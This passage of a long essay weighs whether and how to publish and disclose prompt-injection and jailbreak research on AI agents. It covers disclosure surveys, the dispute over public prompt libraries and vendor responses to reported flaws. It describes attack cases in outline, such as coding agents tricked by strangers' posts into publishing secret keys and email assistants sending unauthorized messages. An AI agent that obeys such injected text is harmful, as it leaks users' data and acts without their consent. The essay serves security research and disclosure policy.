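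The lack of declared disclosures is partly due to what the papers studied. Many used older models, such as BERT, that anyone can download, and their authors may have thought there was nobody to notify. Lent and colleagues disagree, because people still use these models and the companies behind them still distribute official versions. But the survey's search terms didn't include prompt injection or jailbreaks, so its results are weak evidence about researchers who study agents.

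The 36% figure for missing code is also hard to interpret, because it probably includes authors who withheld code to protect users as well as authors who were careless. Lent and colleagues treat missing code as a failure, because attackers will find time to rebuild a published attack and busy defenders may not. But USENIX accepts withholding code as a legitimate way to protect users, and Lent and colleagues also accept it if the authors explain why.

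They recommend contacting the people responsible 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. They want researchers to try to notify someone even when a model is freely downloadable, for instance by emailing the developers or posting on the site that hosts it. They acknowledge that a flaw in a model may be too expensive to fix by retraining, in which case a warning at least lets users decide whether to accept the risk. They point out that a researcher can easily run an experiment on many more models, but each notification still takes a personal exchange.

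Happe and Cito studied a different kind of work, in which researchers use language models to attack computer systems. They identified the two earliest such systems from recent survey papers, then searched for papers that cited either one. This gave them 16 papers on 15 systems. Both read all the papers and listed recurring themes, then merged their lists and reread the papers using the combined list.

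Happe and Cito report that 13 of the 15 systems came with some mention of ethics, but only one paper mentioned an ethics board. The most common argument for publishing, made in 60% of cases, was that it would help defenders prepare. In another 20%, researchers said their system wasn't yet good enough for real attacks. Happe and Cito report that 10 of 15 papers released their code in full, although their table lists 16 papers. Three of those 16 are their own, and they openly favor releasing code, so they aren't neutral judges of the practice.

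Happe and Cito's most useful finding came from comparing ethics sections with results. Singer and colleagues reported that language models using their tool fully succeeded at multistage attacks in five of ten simulated networks. Yet they wrote in their ethics section that the tool's small set of capabilities, including only five exploits, limited the harm it could do. They also gave ongoing disclosure as a reason for withholding their code, although they had tested only artificial networks. Happe and Cito question whom they could have been disclosing to. Anyone publishing a purely theoretical analysis should avoid the same mistake by saying plainly if there was nobody to notify.

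Neither survey can show what researchers did. Some of the 80 teams may have reported their findings privately without mentioning it in their papers, and a team that declares disclosure may have sent one email that nobody answered. USENIX also accepts that authors may prefer to leave out details of why they broke a service's terms of use. Checking what they did would require dated correspondence, confirmation from vendors, or interviews.

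The two surveys' figures aren't comparable either. The first found a discussion of ethics in about 49% of its papers and the second found one for 87% of its systems, but the second covered tools built for attacking computers, which raise ethical questions more obviously. If a conference made ethics appendices mandatory, nearly all its papers would discuss ethics even if nobody behaved differently.

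### Recommendations for AI research

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) covers AI research in general, not only security. The Partnership, a non-profit organization that brings together AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, made six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

| For | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report the paper's contribution and motivation, its possible consequences and the computing power used |
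| Individual researchers | Make it normal to discuss the consequences of research |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences earlier in a project |
| Research leaders | Commend researchers who identify harmful consequences |
| Conferences and journals | Have peer reviewers judge how well authors have considered consequences |
| Conferences and journals | Set up a separate process to evaluate the risks themselves |

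Under the last two recommendations, peer reviewers judge whether the authors have thought carefully about harm, and a separate panel with broader expertise decides what to do about a risky paper. The panel might suggest redacting parts, releasing the work in stages or limiting the code to vetted people. Partnership on AI warns conferences against judging a paper's risk only by what its authors admit, because authors would then learn to hide the worst risks.

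The Partnership also suggests that authors focus on what their own paper makes possible, and write more when the contribution is larger. If a paper on the email assistant only explains a known attack class, its authors can cite an earlier discussion of the harms and add a few sentences. If they predict a new class, they need to discuss the harms in much more detail. However, authors can avoid this work by understating how new their result is. A detailed discussion of misuse can also guide attackers, so the Partnership suggests that authors could submit it in full for review and redact parts before publication.

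Partnership on AI is less sure that coordinated disclosure suits AI, and Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe have also doubted that norms from software security carry over. On its page about publication norms, the Partnership gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits how human vision works, so no company can patch the flaw. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about claims an agent can't check raises a similar problem. An author can tell an assistant's operator that the assistant believes false statements about the user's consent, but nobody is responsible for the general fact that such statements can be impossible to verify.

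### Questions for a reviewer

Suppose a conference receives a paper arguing that strangers' emails can trigger unauthorized messages in any assistant with a particular design. The authors also report that one commercial assistant sent a calendar to an outsider in 12 of 200 attempts. A reviewer could ask them the following questions:

- Have you found a weakness in a design, or also a vulnerability in a product? The general argument names no company, but the 12 successes involve one. The authors should have reported them before submitting, and should state whom they told, when, and what the company did.
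- Who else runs an assistant with this design? The authors can't find every operator, but they can contact the best-known ones or a coordinating organization.
- Whom could publication harm? Besides the assistant's users, the list should include people whose appointments appear in those users' calendars and who never chose to use the assistant.
- What would an attacker learn from this paper that earlier papers didn't reveal? If the answer is only a proof that a known attack is possible, the added risk is small. A wording that works on many assistants is much more useful to an attacker.
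- How did you run the 200 attempts? Accounts that the authors owned, filled with invented appointments, would put little at risk. Emails to strangers' assistants would have exposed real people's data without their consent, and approval from an ethics board wouldn't settle the matter.
- Does your account of the harm match your results? The authors can't claim in the abstract that the attack threatens every such assistant and then write in the ethics section that it is too limited to matter.
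- What have you withheld, and can reviewers see it? Nobody needs the emails to check the argument, but a reviewer can't properly assess the 6% success rate without them.
- What would have persuaded you to delay publication or not publish at all? Authors with no answer may have made the decision before they considered the ethics.

The reviewer might also work for the company whose assistant failed. Lent and colleagues discuss another of Kohno and colleagues' thought experiments, in which a reviewer reads about a severe flaw in an employer's software. A warning to the employer could protect users but would break the confidentiality that USENIX requires of its reviewers. The reviewer doesn't face this choice if the authors told the company about the flaw before submitting the paper.

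## Weighing help to attackers against help to defenders

USENIX leaves authors to judge whether publication would help attackers or defenders more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out factors that determine this. The paper is about people misusing AI, whereas in prompt injection the AI agent is the target, so some of the factors give different results.

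### What tips the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge without the paper, by discovering it or sharing it among themselves, and whether attackers could use it. For defenders, they ask whether publication would bring more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution is possible, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it. They don't count the possibility that another researcher will publish the same thing. Authors often use that excuse, but if all of them relied on it, researchers could never collectively decide to withhold anything.

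For ordinary software bugs, the answers to these questions favor disclosure. An attacker who studies the same program may find the same bug, the vendor can usually remove it completely, and automatic updates can deliver the fix. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing such bugs often favors defense, but they object that AI researchers adopted this conclusion from computer security even though the facts behind it may not hold for AI.

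An agent is an intermediate case, because its operator can change the harness but can only make the model's mistakes rarer. So whether publishing an architecture-based analysis helps defenders more than attackers depends on which attack class it predicts and whether the remedy is in the harness or the model.

The four attack classes that Pant and colleagues list had already been published by other people, so attackers would have found them anyway. The evidence is mixed on whether attackers would find an unfamiliar class on their own. *How (not) to hack AI?* observes that attacks on language models are much easier to write by hand than attacks on image classifiers, so someone could discover a new class without knowing any theory. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* describes attackers as already sharing tools and acting together, in which case one discovery would reach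 many of them. However, the security company Sophos (2026) reports that AI is speeding up attacks without producing new types. That finding is about criminals who use AI, not attacks on agents, but it suggests that most of these criminals aren't deriving attack classes from first principles.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) suggests asking whether a release only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. A proof that some email can make the assistant send an unauthorized message only documents a weakness, because the attacker still has to find the email. A description of an attack class may make exploitation materially easier. *SIR* (2026) presents an automated system that finds injections against computer-operating agents and produces general attack principles in plain language that work across tasks and models. Its ethics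 statement concedes that publishing principles, as well as examples, may help adversaries. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defense against jailbreaks, also acknowledges that describing how defenses fail may help future attackers reason about them.

Knowledge of a technique may also matter less than skill in combining techniques. Anthropic describes an espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025, in which the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors do but stood out for how they used an AI agent to coordinate the work. If that is typical, publishing one more attack class adds little to what the most capable attackers can do, though it may still help less capable ones.

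The analysis helps defenders if it gives them something they can act on. Schulhoff argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that every current language model can be broken, so automated attack tools always find something. An operator therefore learns very little from another report that the email assistant can be broken, but a report that strangers' mail can trigger the sending tool identifies a permission to restrict. SpecterOps' *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026) argues that most of the risk in companies' AI systems comes from familiar security failures in systems that now have more access and autonomy. If so, familiar remedies such as least privilege should prevent a good deal of harm even though the weakness in the model remains.

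These remedies don't reach all users equally. An operator that runs the email assistant as an online service can change the harness for every user at once, but people who run their own copies have to make the change themselves. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* counts models with downloadable weights as a special risk because nobody can patch them centrally.

The case for publishing is therefore strongest when attackers already know the attack class and operators can easily block it in the harness, and weakest when the class is new and the only effective defense is removing a feature users want.

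### The dispute over publishing prompts

In November 2025, the security researcher Disesdi Cox complained in a post titled "AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem" that companies paid to attack AI systems were putting libraries of their prompts online. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and OPSEC (operational security) means keeping useful information away from adversaries.

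Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, replied to Cox's post the same day and quoted much of it. Cox argued that disclosing a successful prompt makes nobody safer, because no security fix exists. A company that hardens its system against even 50,000 prompts is still open to a nearly infinite number of variations, and attackers can keep varying a published prompt until something works. She concluded that a red team with a public prompt library endangers every client it has had.

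Miessler answered that defenders benefit from knowing how attacks work even when they can't stop all of them, and that a 50% to 90% reduction in risk would be significant. He gave no source for those figures. He also argued that capable attackers already knew how to build systems that combine and refine prompts automatically, and that soon almost anyone could build one with a single request to an AI model. He had heard the same objection raised about Metasploit, a free toolkit of ready-made exploits that both security testers and criminals use.

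The Metasploit comparison is weaker than it looks, because many exploits in such toolkits target known flaws that vendors have patched, so a company can run one to check that it has installed the patch. Running a published prompt against an agent shows only whether that wording works. The earlier critics also weren't necessarily wrong. Miessler says he had his AI system research the question and got mixed results, which he read as favoring defenders. IBM's Patrick Fussell thinks sharing among professionals has usually been worthwhile, but he writes that government-backed attackers adopted Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, almost as soon as it came out.

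Miessler's best point is that the testers he knows keep private the prompts that worked on clients and share only the technique or category. If that is normal practice, most of Cox's criticism applies to companies that behave worse than their peers. But Miessler is describing himself and his friends, and neither he nor Cox counted how many companies follow this practice.

### Testing Cox's mathematics

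Cox says that her case rests on mathematics, in particular on *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), which she wrote with Niklas Bunzel. The paper discusses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. Such examples often transfer, meaning that one built against a stand-in model also fools the real target. It cites a 2017 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, who found that transferable examples may fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions, which means an attacker could alter an input in about 25 independent directions. Cox and Bunzel write that two models' regions are more likely to overlap when the regions have more dimensions.

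Dimension alone doesn't explain why attacks transfer between models. If two flat regions with *a* and *b* dimensions pass through the same point in random directions in an *n*-dimensional space, they share other points only if *a* + *b* is greater than *n*. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, so two random 25-dimensional regions through the same point would almost certainly meet nowhere else. When attacks transfer, it is because different models learn similar boundaries between categories, as Cox and Bunzel also say. This similarity has to be measured for each kind of model. Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, and their suggested thresholds for judging whether two models are similar come from convolutional networks, which are used mostly for images.

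The move from images to prompts also needs its own evidence, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount in any direction but can't change a word that way. The 2026 competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe gives Cox better support, since attacks that had beaten the most resistant model often worked on the others. Published prompts can evidently be useful against models they weren't written for, whether or not a 25-dimensional region is involved.

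Cox and Bunzel conclude that the evidence casts doubt on whether testing can provide "full or even adequate coverage." Their arguments support the doubt about full coverage, since nobody can test every input, but a tester who finds the most common attacks may still have done an adequate job. They also cite a proof that a simple learning problem with outliers is NP-complete, which makes a fast method that solves every case very unlikely. But that problem is about fitting a model to contaminated data, and we can't infer from its difficulty how many attacks a practical test would miss. They then propose testing with several stand-in models, some similar to the target and some different, to make attacks harder, which suggests that they consider testing useful.

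*AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (Cox, 2026) makes larger claims for the same work than the paper does. It says the method can map the vulnerable regions of any AI system, whereas the paper calls this "likely infeasible" and proposes choosing stand-in models instead.

Cox (2026), in *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work*, also claims support from a theorem by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, which NIST announced in June 2026. The theorem builds on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems and states that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will evade them. This supports Cox's claim that guardrails can't be complete. But her objection to prompt libraries requires that the evading prompt be close to a published one, and the theorem doesn't imply that. NIST says the proof gives attackers no recipe for finding new exploits. Vassilev also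 recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates and limits on the damage an attack can do, which conflicts with Cox's description of current red teaming as worthless.

Vassilev's stated goal does support one part of her case. He wants finding new exploits to take so much effort that attackers give up, and a free library of working prompts reduces that effort. Suppose an attacker's attempts are independent and succeed 3.2% of the time, as they did overall in the competition. The attacker then needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.032, or about 31, attempts to get one success. If variations on a published prompt succeed half the time, the average falls to two, so the prompt saves about 29 attempts. Against a model where 0.5% of attempts succeed, it saves about 198.

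This calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible prompts. If working prompts are common, an attacker can find one without help, so the library matters little. It matters most against well-defended agents, where working prompts are rare. It also matters more when each attempt is slow or risky. An attacker who practices on a private copy of an agent might make 198 attempts in an afternoon, but one who has to send 198 suspicious emails to a company that watches for them will probably get caught.

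### Which arguments also apply to attack classes

Cox and Miessler were arguing about prompts, which are payloads. An architecture-based analysis may contain no payloads, so not all of their arguments apply to it.

| Argument | One published prompt | A newly described attack class |
|---|---|---|
| No complete patch exists (Cox) | True, though a filter can block the exact wording | True of the model, though a change to the harness may block much of the class |
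| Variations are nearly endless (Cox) | Blocking one achieves little | Favors publication, because one defense may cover many variations |
| Attackers can start from published material (Cox) | Applies directly | Applies if they can turn the description into prompts |
| Partial defenses reduce risk (Miessler) | Weak, because attackers can reword | Strong if the description shows what to restrict |
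| Attackers already know (Miessler) | Often true | Not true of a new class, unless attackers found it first |
| People said the same about Metasploit (Miessler) | A fair comparison, since both are ready to use | A poor one, since there is nothing to run |

Ordinary malware shows the same pattern as the second row. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, after researchers released the code for one exploit, copies appeared, most of them trivially reformatted, and the security company ReversingLabs wrote detection rules around a piece of text that the exploit can't work without. Prompt injections have no such text in common, but all the attacks in a class may still have the same effect. For example, every email that makes the assistant send an unauthorized message leads to a call to the sending tool, and the harness can check that call however the email was worded.

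The fifth row is the most important for an author with a new result. "Attackers already know" is a good reason to publish another explanation of a known class. An author who claims to have predicted a new class can't rely on it, because the more original the prediction, the less likely it is that attackers already have it. Some authors argue instead that attackers would find it anyway. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) describes a weakness specific to state-space models, an alternative to the transformer, and comes with code for testing it. The paper states that determined adversaries could discover such threats independently. This prediction about attackers may be right, but the paper's ethics statement offers no evidence for it.

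*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) defends its release of new jailbreaks by arguing that others at least as powerful already exist. It adds that researchers should fix the problem now, while language models can't yet do extreme harm on their own. This second reason weakens as models become more capable. By July 2026, Rescorla was writing in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that existing models could already mount sophisticated cyberattacks. The first reason is also weaker for attack classes than for individual jailbreaks. Ten prompts that use one known trick may help an attacker no more than a single prompt would, but a second class can get around a defense built for the first.

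Some evidence also suggests that a description of an attack can be enough to help attackers. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's adaptive experiment, an attacking model told which kind of false claim to prefer usually succeeded with its first email. The model had other advantages, but an author still can't assume that leaving out the prompts makes a paper useless to attackers.

Cox faced this decision with her own method for testing AI systems, which she writes is "also an adversarial tool". She says she published it because the heads of AI security companies had ignored her warnings for more than a year. This is consistent with her objection to prompt libraries, since a method can help defenders in ways that a single prompt can't. But she says that defenders ignored the paper for six months while adversaries had time to use it. She offers no evidence that any did, but an author should take the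 possibility seriously, because publishing a class does no good if only attackers read the paper.

### When language models read the papers

Miessler and Cox both assumed that someone has to work to turn published material into an attack. Fussell (2026), in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, argues that AI is removing much of that work. Fussell runs the IBM group that simulates attacks for clients. He writes that six years ago, an attacker who read about a new technique still had to set up a lab, fix mistakes and practice, which gave defenders time to respond. Now models train on the public internet, including security blogs and conference talks, and can help an inexperienced attacker use a technique.

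Fussell presents no measurements, but several experiments from 2026 bear on his claim. The most direct is *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), in which AI agents read papers about jailbreaks and write programs that carry out the attacks described. The agents took an average of 28.2 minutes per paper, without human involvement. The system's developers ran 30 attacks produced this way on ten models to compare the models fairly. However, the papers mostly set out a procedure in detail, and some of the attacks already had public code. Turning such a paper into a program is much easier than inventing an attack knowing only that its class exists.

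Research on ordinary software flaws comes closer to that harder task, because it often starts from a short public description. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) tested a system that takes a flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue and writes code to demonstrate the flaw. It succeeded 82.9% of the time on one collection of real vulnerabilities and 54.3% of the time on another, with 617 vulnerabilities across the two.

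In *FORGE* (2026), a system generated a test application for each of 603 catalogued flaws and then attacked it. It triggered the flaw in 409 cases (67.8%) but gained full control in only 33 of them. The experiment cost about $900, an average of $1.50 per flaw tried. Most failures came in building the test application, and the system triggered the flaw in 96.5% of the 424 applications it did build. The low cost and high success rate come from attacking small applications made for the purpose, so they are weak evidence of how a company's defended systems would fare.

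None of these experiments started from an architecture-based analysis. A better experiment would vary how much information the model gets, as *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) does for software flaws by supplying different combinations of descriptions, advisories and related GitHub material. Researchers could set up isolated test agents and give one group of attacking models only the known weakness, a second group the attack class as well, and a third group working prompts. Publishing the class would probably give automated attackers little if the second group did no better than the first. If the second group did nearly as well as the third, leaving out the prompts would protect hardly anyone.

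Fussell's mechanism and the one in these experiments also differ in how soon a new paper can help attackers. If models learn techniques only in training, the paper won't help until somebody trains a model on it. A model that can read the paper directly can help attackers on the day it appears. Asking AI companies to exclude attack papers from their training data would therefore not prevent this faster kind of help.

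Defenders can use the same tools. The operator of the email assistant could have a model read a new paper and run the resulting tests within a few hours. But if the assistant fails a test, the operator still has to fix the weakness, which may mean redesigning permissions, checking that legitimate tasks still run and persuading users to accept another approval step. An attacker who gets a working prompt has fewer steps left. Automation therefore probably speeds up attackers more than defenders, though none of these studies compared the two.

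Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into private groups where members trust one another. He admits that newcomers would find it harder to learn, and that security teams relying on public research would have to form private partnerships. Organizations already disagree about a similar retreat in open-source software. Willison (2026) criticized Britain's National Health Service for closing its public code repositories after a project called Glasswing reported vulnerabilities to it. Private sharing has a further problem for an architecture-based analysis, because the operators who need it may be small companies that no such group would think to invite.

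### A break-even calculation

A made-up example shows how the disagreements combine. Suppose an author has found a new class of attack on email assistants. If the author publishes and nobody improves their defenses, attackers will cause 1,000 incidents over the next year. If the author stays silent, some attackers will find the class anyway and cause 800. Publication also leads some operators to adopt defenses, which stop a share *d* of the 1,000 incidents. Publishing reduces the total only if

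1,000 × (1 − *d*) < 800,

which means that the defenses must stop more than 20%. If attackers would have caused only 200 incidents without the paper, the defenses must stop more than 80%. In general,

break-even share = 1 − (incidents without publication ÷ incidents with publication and no new defenses).

The calculation assumes that every incident is equally harmful, that attackers who fail don't switch to something else, that defenses cost nothing, and that they work against everyone, including attackers who never read the paper. The 800 has to account for any defenses operators would have adopted anyway once attacks began.

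The least realistic assumption is that the defenses are in place from the first day. If incidents are spread evenly over the year and the defenses arrive after six months, the defenses can affect only half of the 1,000 incidents. They must therefore stop twice as large a share of that half to prevent the same number.

| Incidents without publication | Share to stop if defenses are immediate | Share to stop if defenses take six months |
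|---|---|---|
| 950 | 5% | 10% |
| 800 | 20% | 40% |
| 500 | 50% | 100% |
| 200 | 80% | Impossible |

In the bottom row, 200 incidents would happen within about ten weeks, so even a perfect defense would have to arrive by then. Fussell's argument matters most in this column. If models let attackers use a paper within hours while operators still take months, more of the harm comes before any defense.

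Slow adoption has a similar effect. If Miessler's 50% to 90% is accurate but only half of the operators, accounting for half of the incidents, adopt the defenses, the overall reduction is 25% to 45%. That is enough if attackers would have caused 800 incidents anyway, but far too little if they would have caused 200.

Miessler would presumably estimate close to 1,000 incidents without publication, so almost any useful defense would justify publishing. Cox, speaking of published prompts, would estimate that defenses stop almost none, in which case publication does harm whenever it enables even one extra incident. Both could be right about prompts for known classes. If another prompt raises the total from 980 to 1,000, defenses need to stop only 2% of incidents to offset the increase, but a filter that blocks one wording may not stop even that many. A new class could add many more incidents,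 and defenses developed in response could also stop many more, so the author's estimates matter more for new classes.

Those estimates have little data behind them. *First Public Confirmation of Threat Actors Targeting AI Systems* (2026) describes a year of asking people whether they would know if someone attacked their AI systems, and the answer was almost always no. If companies can't count incidents now, nobody can say with confidence how many a paper caused or prevented. An author can still say which row of the table seems closest and why, and a reviewer can challenge the reason.

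The example also compares publication only with silence, but an author has other choices. Suppose a private warning to the largest operators would cut the 800 incidents to 500. The defenses that follow publication would then have to stop more than 50%, rather than 20%, to do better than the warning. Withholding a paper doesn't by itself produce that reduction. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of research on language-model agents built for attack, found 27 papers that had withheld their code or prompts, and could find no other concrete protective step in any of them.

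## Reporting a weakness that no single vendor can patch

A private warning reduces harm only if it reaches somebody who can change the agent. For a bug in one product, that is the vendor. When an analysis is based on an architecture, the researcher first has to work out who could act on it, which products use that design, where their makers accept such reports, and how long to delay publication for their benefit.

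### Whether anyone can act on the report

Preamble, a company that sells security software for AI systems, privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, before the attack had that name. According to Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, there was no quick, easy fix for GPT-3, the language model concerned. The weakness stayed quiet for some months but was still unrepaired when other researchers found it independently and it went viral on Twitter.

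That report concerned a model. An agent also has a harness, which its maker can change, so a report about an agent has a better chance of achieving something. The security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, reported the same weakness in three coding agents. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, describes agents that run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when somebody posts to a software project. The agent reads the post, even a stranger's, while it has access to the project's secret keys. The researchers got each agent to publish such keys on GitHub, where the stranger could read them. Guan's account and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* give these responses:

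| Vendor and agent | Bounty | Reply | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, but said it hadn't designed the agent to withstand prompt injection | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
| Google, Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub (owned by Microsoft), Copilot Agent | $500 | First closed the report as a known issue, later called it an architectural limitation | Said it was looking for ways to restrict access further |

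Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's change left the agent with the same tools. He said the attack still worked in principle on Anthropic's agent, with a different payload, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass after the change. He would rather vendors list the few tools an agent needs and withhold the rest. A vendor can do that without retraining a model, and a customer often can too. All three vendors could have responded to the reports by narrowing their agents' permissions, but two of them mostly tried to block the reported attacks instead.

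Michael Bargury, another security researcher, argued against private reporting of most successful injections in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a 2025 post on his blog, mbgsec. He says a vendor that asks for private reports implies that it can fix what researchers report. But when it blocks one prompt, another turns up, often the same day, and defenders who hear that the problem is "fixed" relax when they shouldn't. In his view, a successful injection demonstrates the tradeoff the vendor made between power and risk, because an attacker who controls an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user. Customers can't judge that tradeoff unless they see what can go wrong. He recommends treating injections like malware, which researchers share publicly without first reporting each new variant to Microsoft or Apple.

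The comparison with malware is imperfect. As Bargury notes, malware researchers actually share a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so defenders can recognize the file without anyone giving it to attackers. A hash is much less useful for recognizing a prompt, because anyone can change one word and produce a new hash. Researchers would have to share the prompt itself or describe the technique.

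But Bargury does want private reports in some cases, because vendors sometimes make a risky choice without realizing it. "Disclosures should be about the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt," he writes. An architecture-based analysis is close to what he thinks vendors should receive, provided it identifies something they can change, such as the email assistant's permission to send messages while reading strangers' mail.

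Reporting the weakness to the model's developer may still help, since better training can make failures rarer. But the improvement may not come until the next model, so the author has no obvious date to wait for before publishing.

### Which products share the weakness

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee, also tested coding agents from several vendors. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he tried one attack on the public code repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In this attack, a stranger files a bug report containing commands, and the agent gets approval to run them and posts the output where the stranger can see it.

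Meged found a different fault in each product. Anthropic's agent approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output because that was the default. In Google's, a restriction the operator had set didn't apply when the command ran. In OpenAI's, one stage of a job could leave material that the next stage trusted. Meged describes all three as the same mistake, in which the harness makes a safety decision early and later stages rely on it without checking that it still holds.

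So the three companies shared an attack class but probably no faulty code. A patch from one would not protect customers of the other two. A bug report to one, passed on unchanged, might not help the others much either, because they would be looking for a fault they don't have when they need a description of the attack class.

Lauren McIlvenny works at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which runs the disclosure center CERT/CC. She says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who report a flaw usually see one system and don't check whether other vendors "share the same structural weakness". The author of an architecture-based analysis is in a better position, because the premises of the argument tell them what to look for. To find other assistants that might send unauthorized messages, the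 author can ask of each one:

- Does text from strangers enter the context?
- Can the model send messages, or reach anything secret, while that text is there?
- Does anything outside the model check the action before it takes effect?

Product documentation will often answer the first two questions, and a test on the author's own account may answer the third. Guan reasoned similarly when he wrote that his pattern probably applies to chat bots, deployment tools and email agents. He hadn't tested those, but his prediction would have given the maker of the email assistant reason to check its own design.

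Customers also need to know about the weakness, and vendors don't always tell them. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reported that none of Guan's three vendors had published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier, the catalogue number security teams use to track a flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that Anthropic had only updated its documentation. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their systems to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the danger. The vendors didn't answer Lyons's questions, so their reasons aren't known, but they may have thought that an advisory needs a repaired version to recommend. Google did publish an advisory for Meged's finding in its coding agent, with the maximum severity score of 10.0. It called the change an "Update to the Trust Model", which Meged praised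 because it made clear to customers that the problem was structural.

### Jailbreak reports and agent reports go to different places

Many AI companies have one route for reports that a model says something harmful and another for reports that a product harms its user. An author who chooses the wrong one may get no reply, or may have to sign away the right to publish.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the routes for reporting jailbreaks as of August. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They know the reporting system first-hand, and they would also benefit from better terms.

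They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies run bounty programs for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a severity grade based on undisclosed criteria. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works across a wide range of requests. The jailbreak must produce detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants may say that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has resolved it.

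Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similarly broad terms from OpenAI, which cover all prompts, completions, findings and communications. They add that these agreements leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone studying a class of attacks. If a researcher submits one jailbreak as an example, the agreement might also cover the general explanation of why it works, so it makes sense to settle this before submitting anything.

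Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks, which get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with hacking, is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without an NDA, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risks, because the US government reportedly had access to the model suspended over its cyber capabilities within days of its launch. The order of events fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

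Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offered less, excluding jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programs they had. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. He and Gleave suggest that companies may fear creating a record that could help someone sue them for negligence. They cite legal scholars who warned of that incentive, but they cite no case in which a company ignored a report for that reason.

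When Google launched a bounty program for AI products in October 2025, it left out jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that such a program isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google asks people to report these issues through its products instead, so that the reports include details such as the model and context. It has also said that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines.

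Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's in-product reporting, where a thumbs-down button let them label a response as unsafe but not explain the method behind it. Nobody acknowledged the report. A separate legal form came with a warning that Google might take no action. These tools would be even less useful to someone reporting an architecture-based analysis, who may have no response to mark as unsafe.

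Google has a point that bounties, which pay for one finding at a time, are poorly suited to a problem with endless variations. Meged makes a related criticism of Anthropic, that paying for each bypass separately implies each one is closed, while the weakness behind them remains. He still thinks the company was right to pay and says it treated him well. But these are objections to paying per jailbreak, and Google could still accept a written description of a method and confirm that somebody had read it.

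Reports about agents have a better chance, even at Google. The same program accepts attacks that change a victim's account or data, for which it pays up to $20,000 in Google's main products, and attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google counts an issue as AI-related when interaction with a generative model is an integral part of it. So when Google excludes prompt injection, it seems to mean tricking the model, and the program still covers some of the harm that follows. If Google made the email assistant, the author should report that it sends out calendars without approval and give the stranger's email as the cause.

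The two kinds of report also use different severity scales. Guan's score of 9.4 came from a general scale for software flaws. For cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic and its partners have drafted a separate scale from 0 to 4. It is based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can find out about it.

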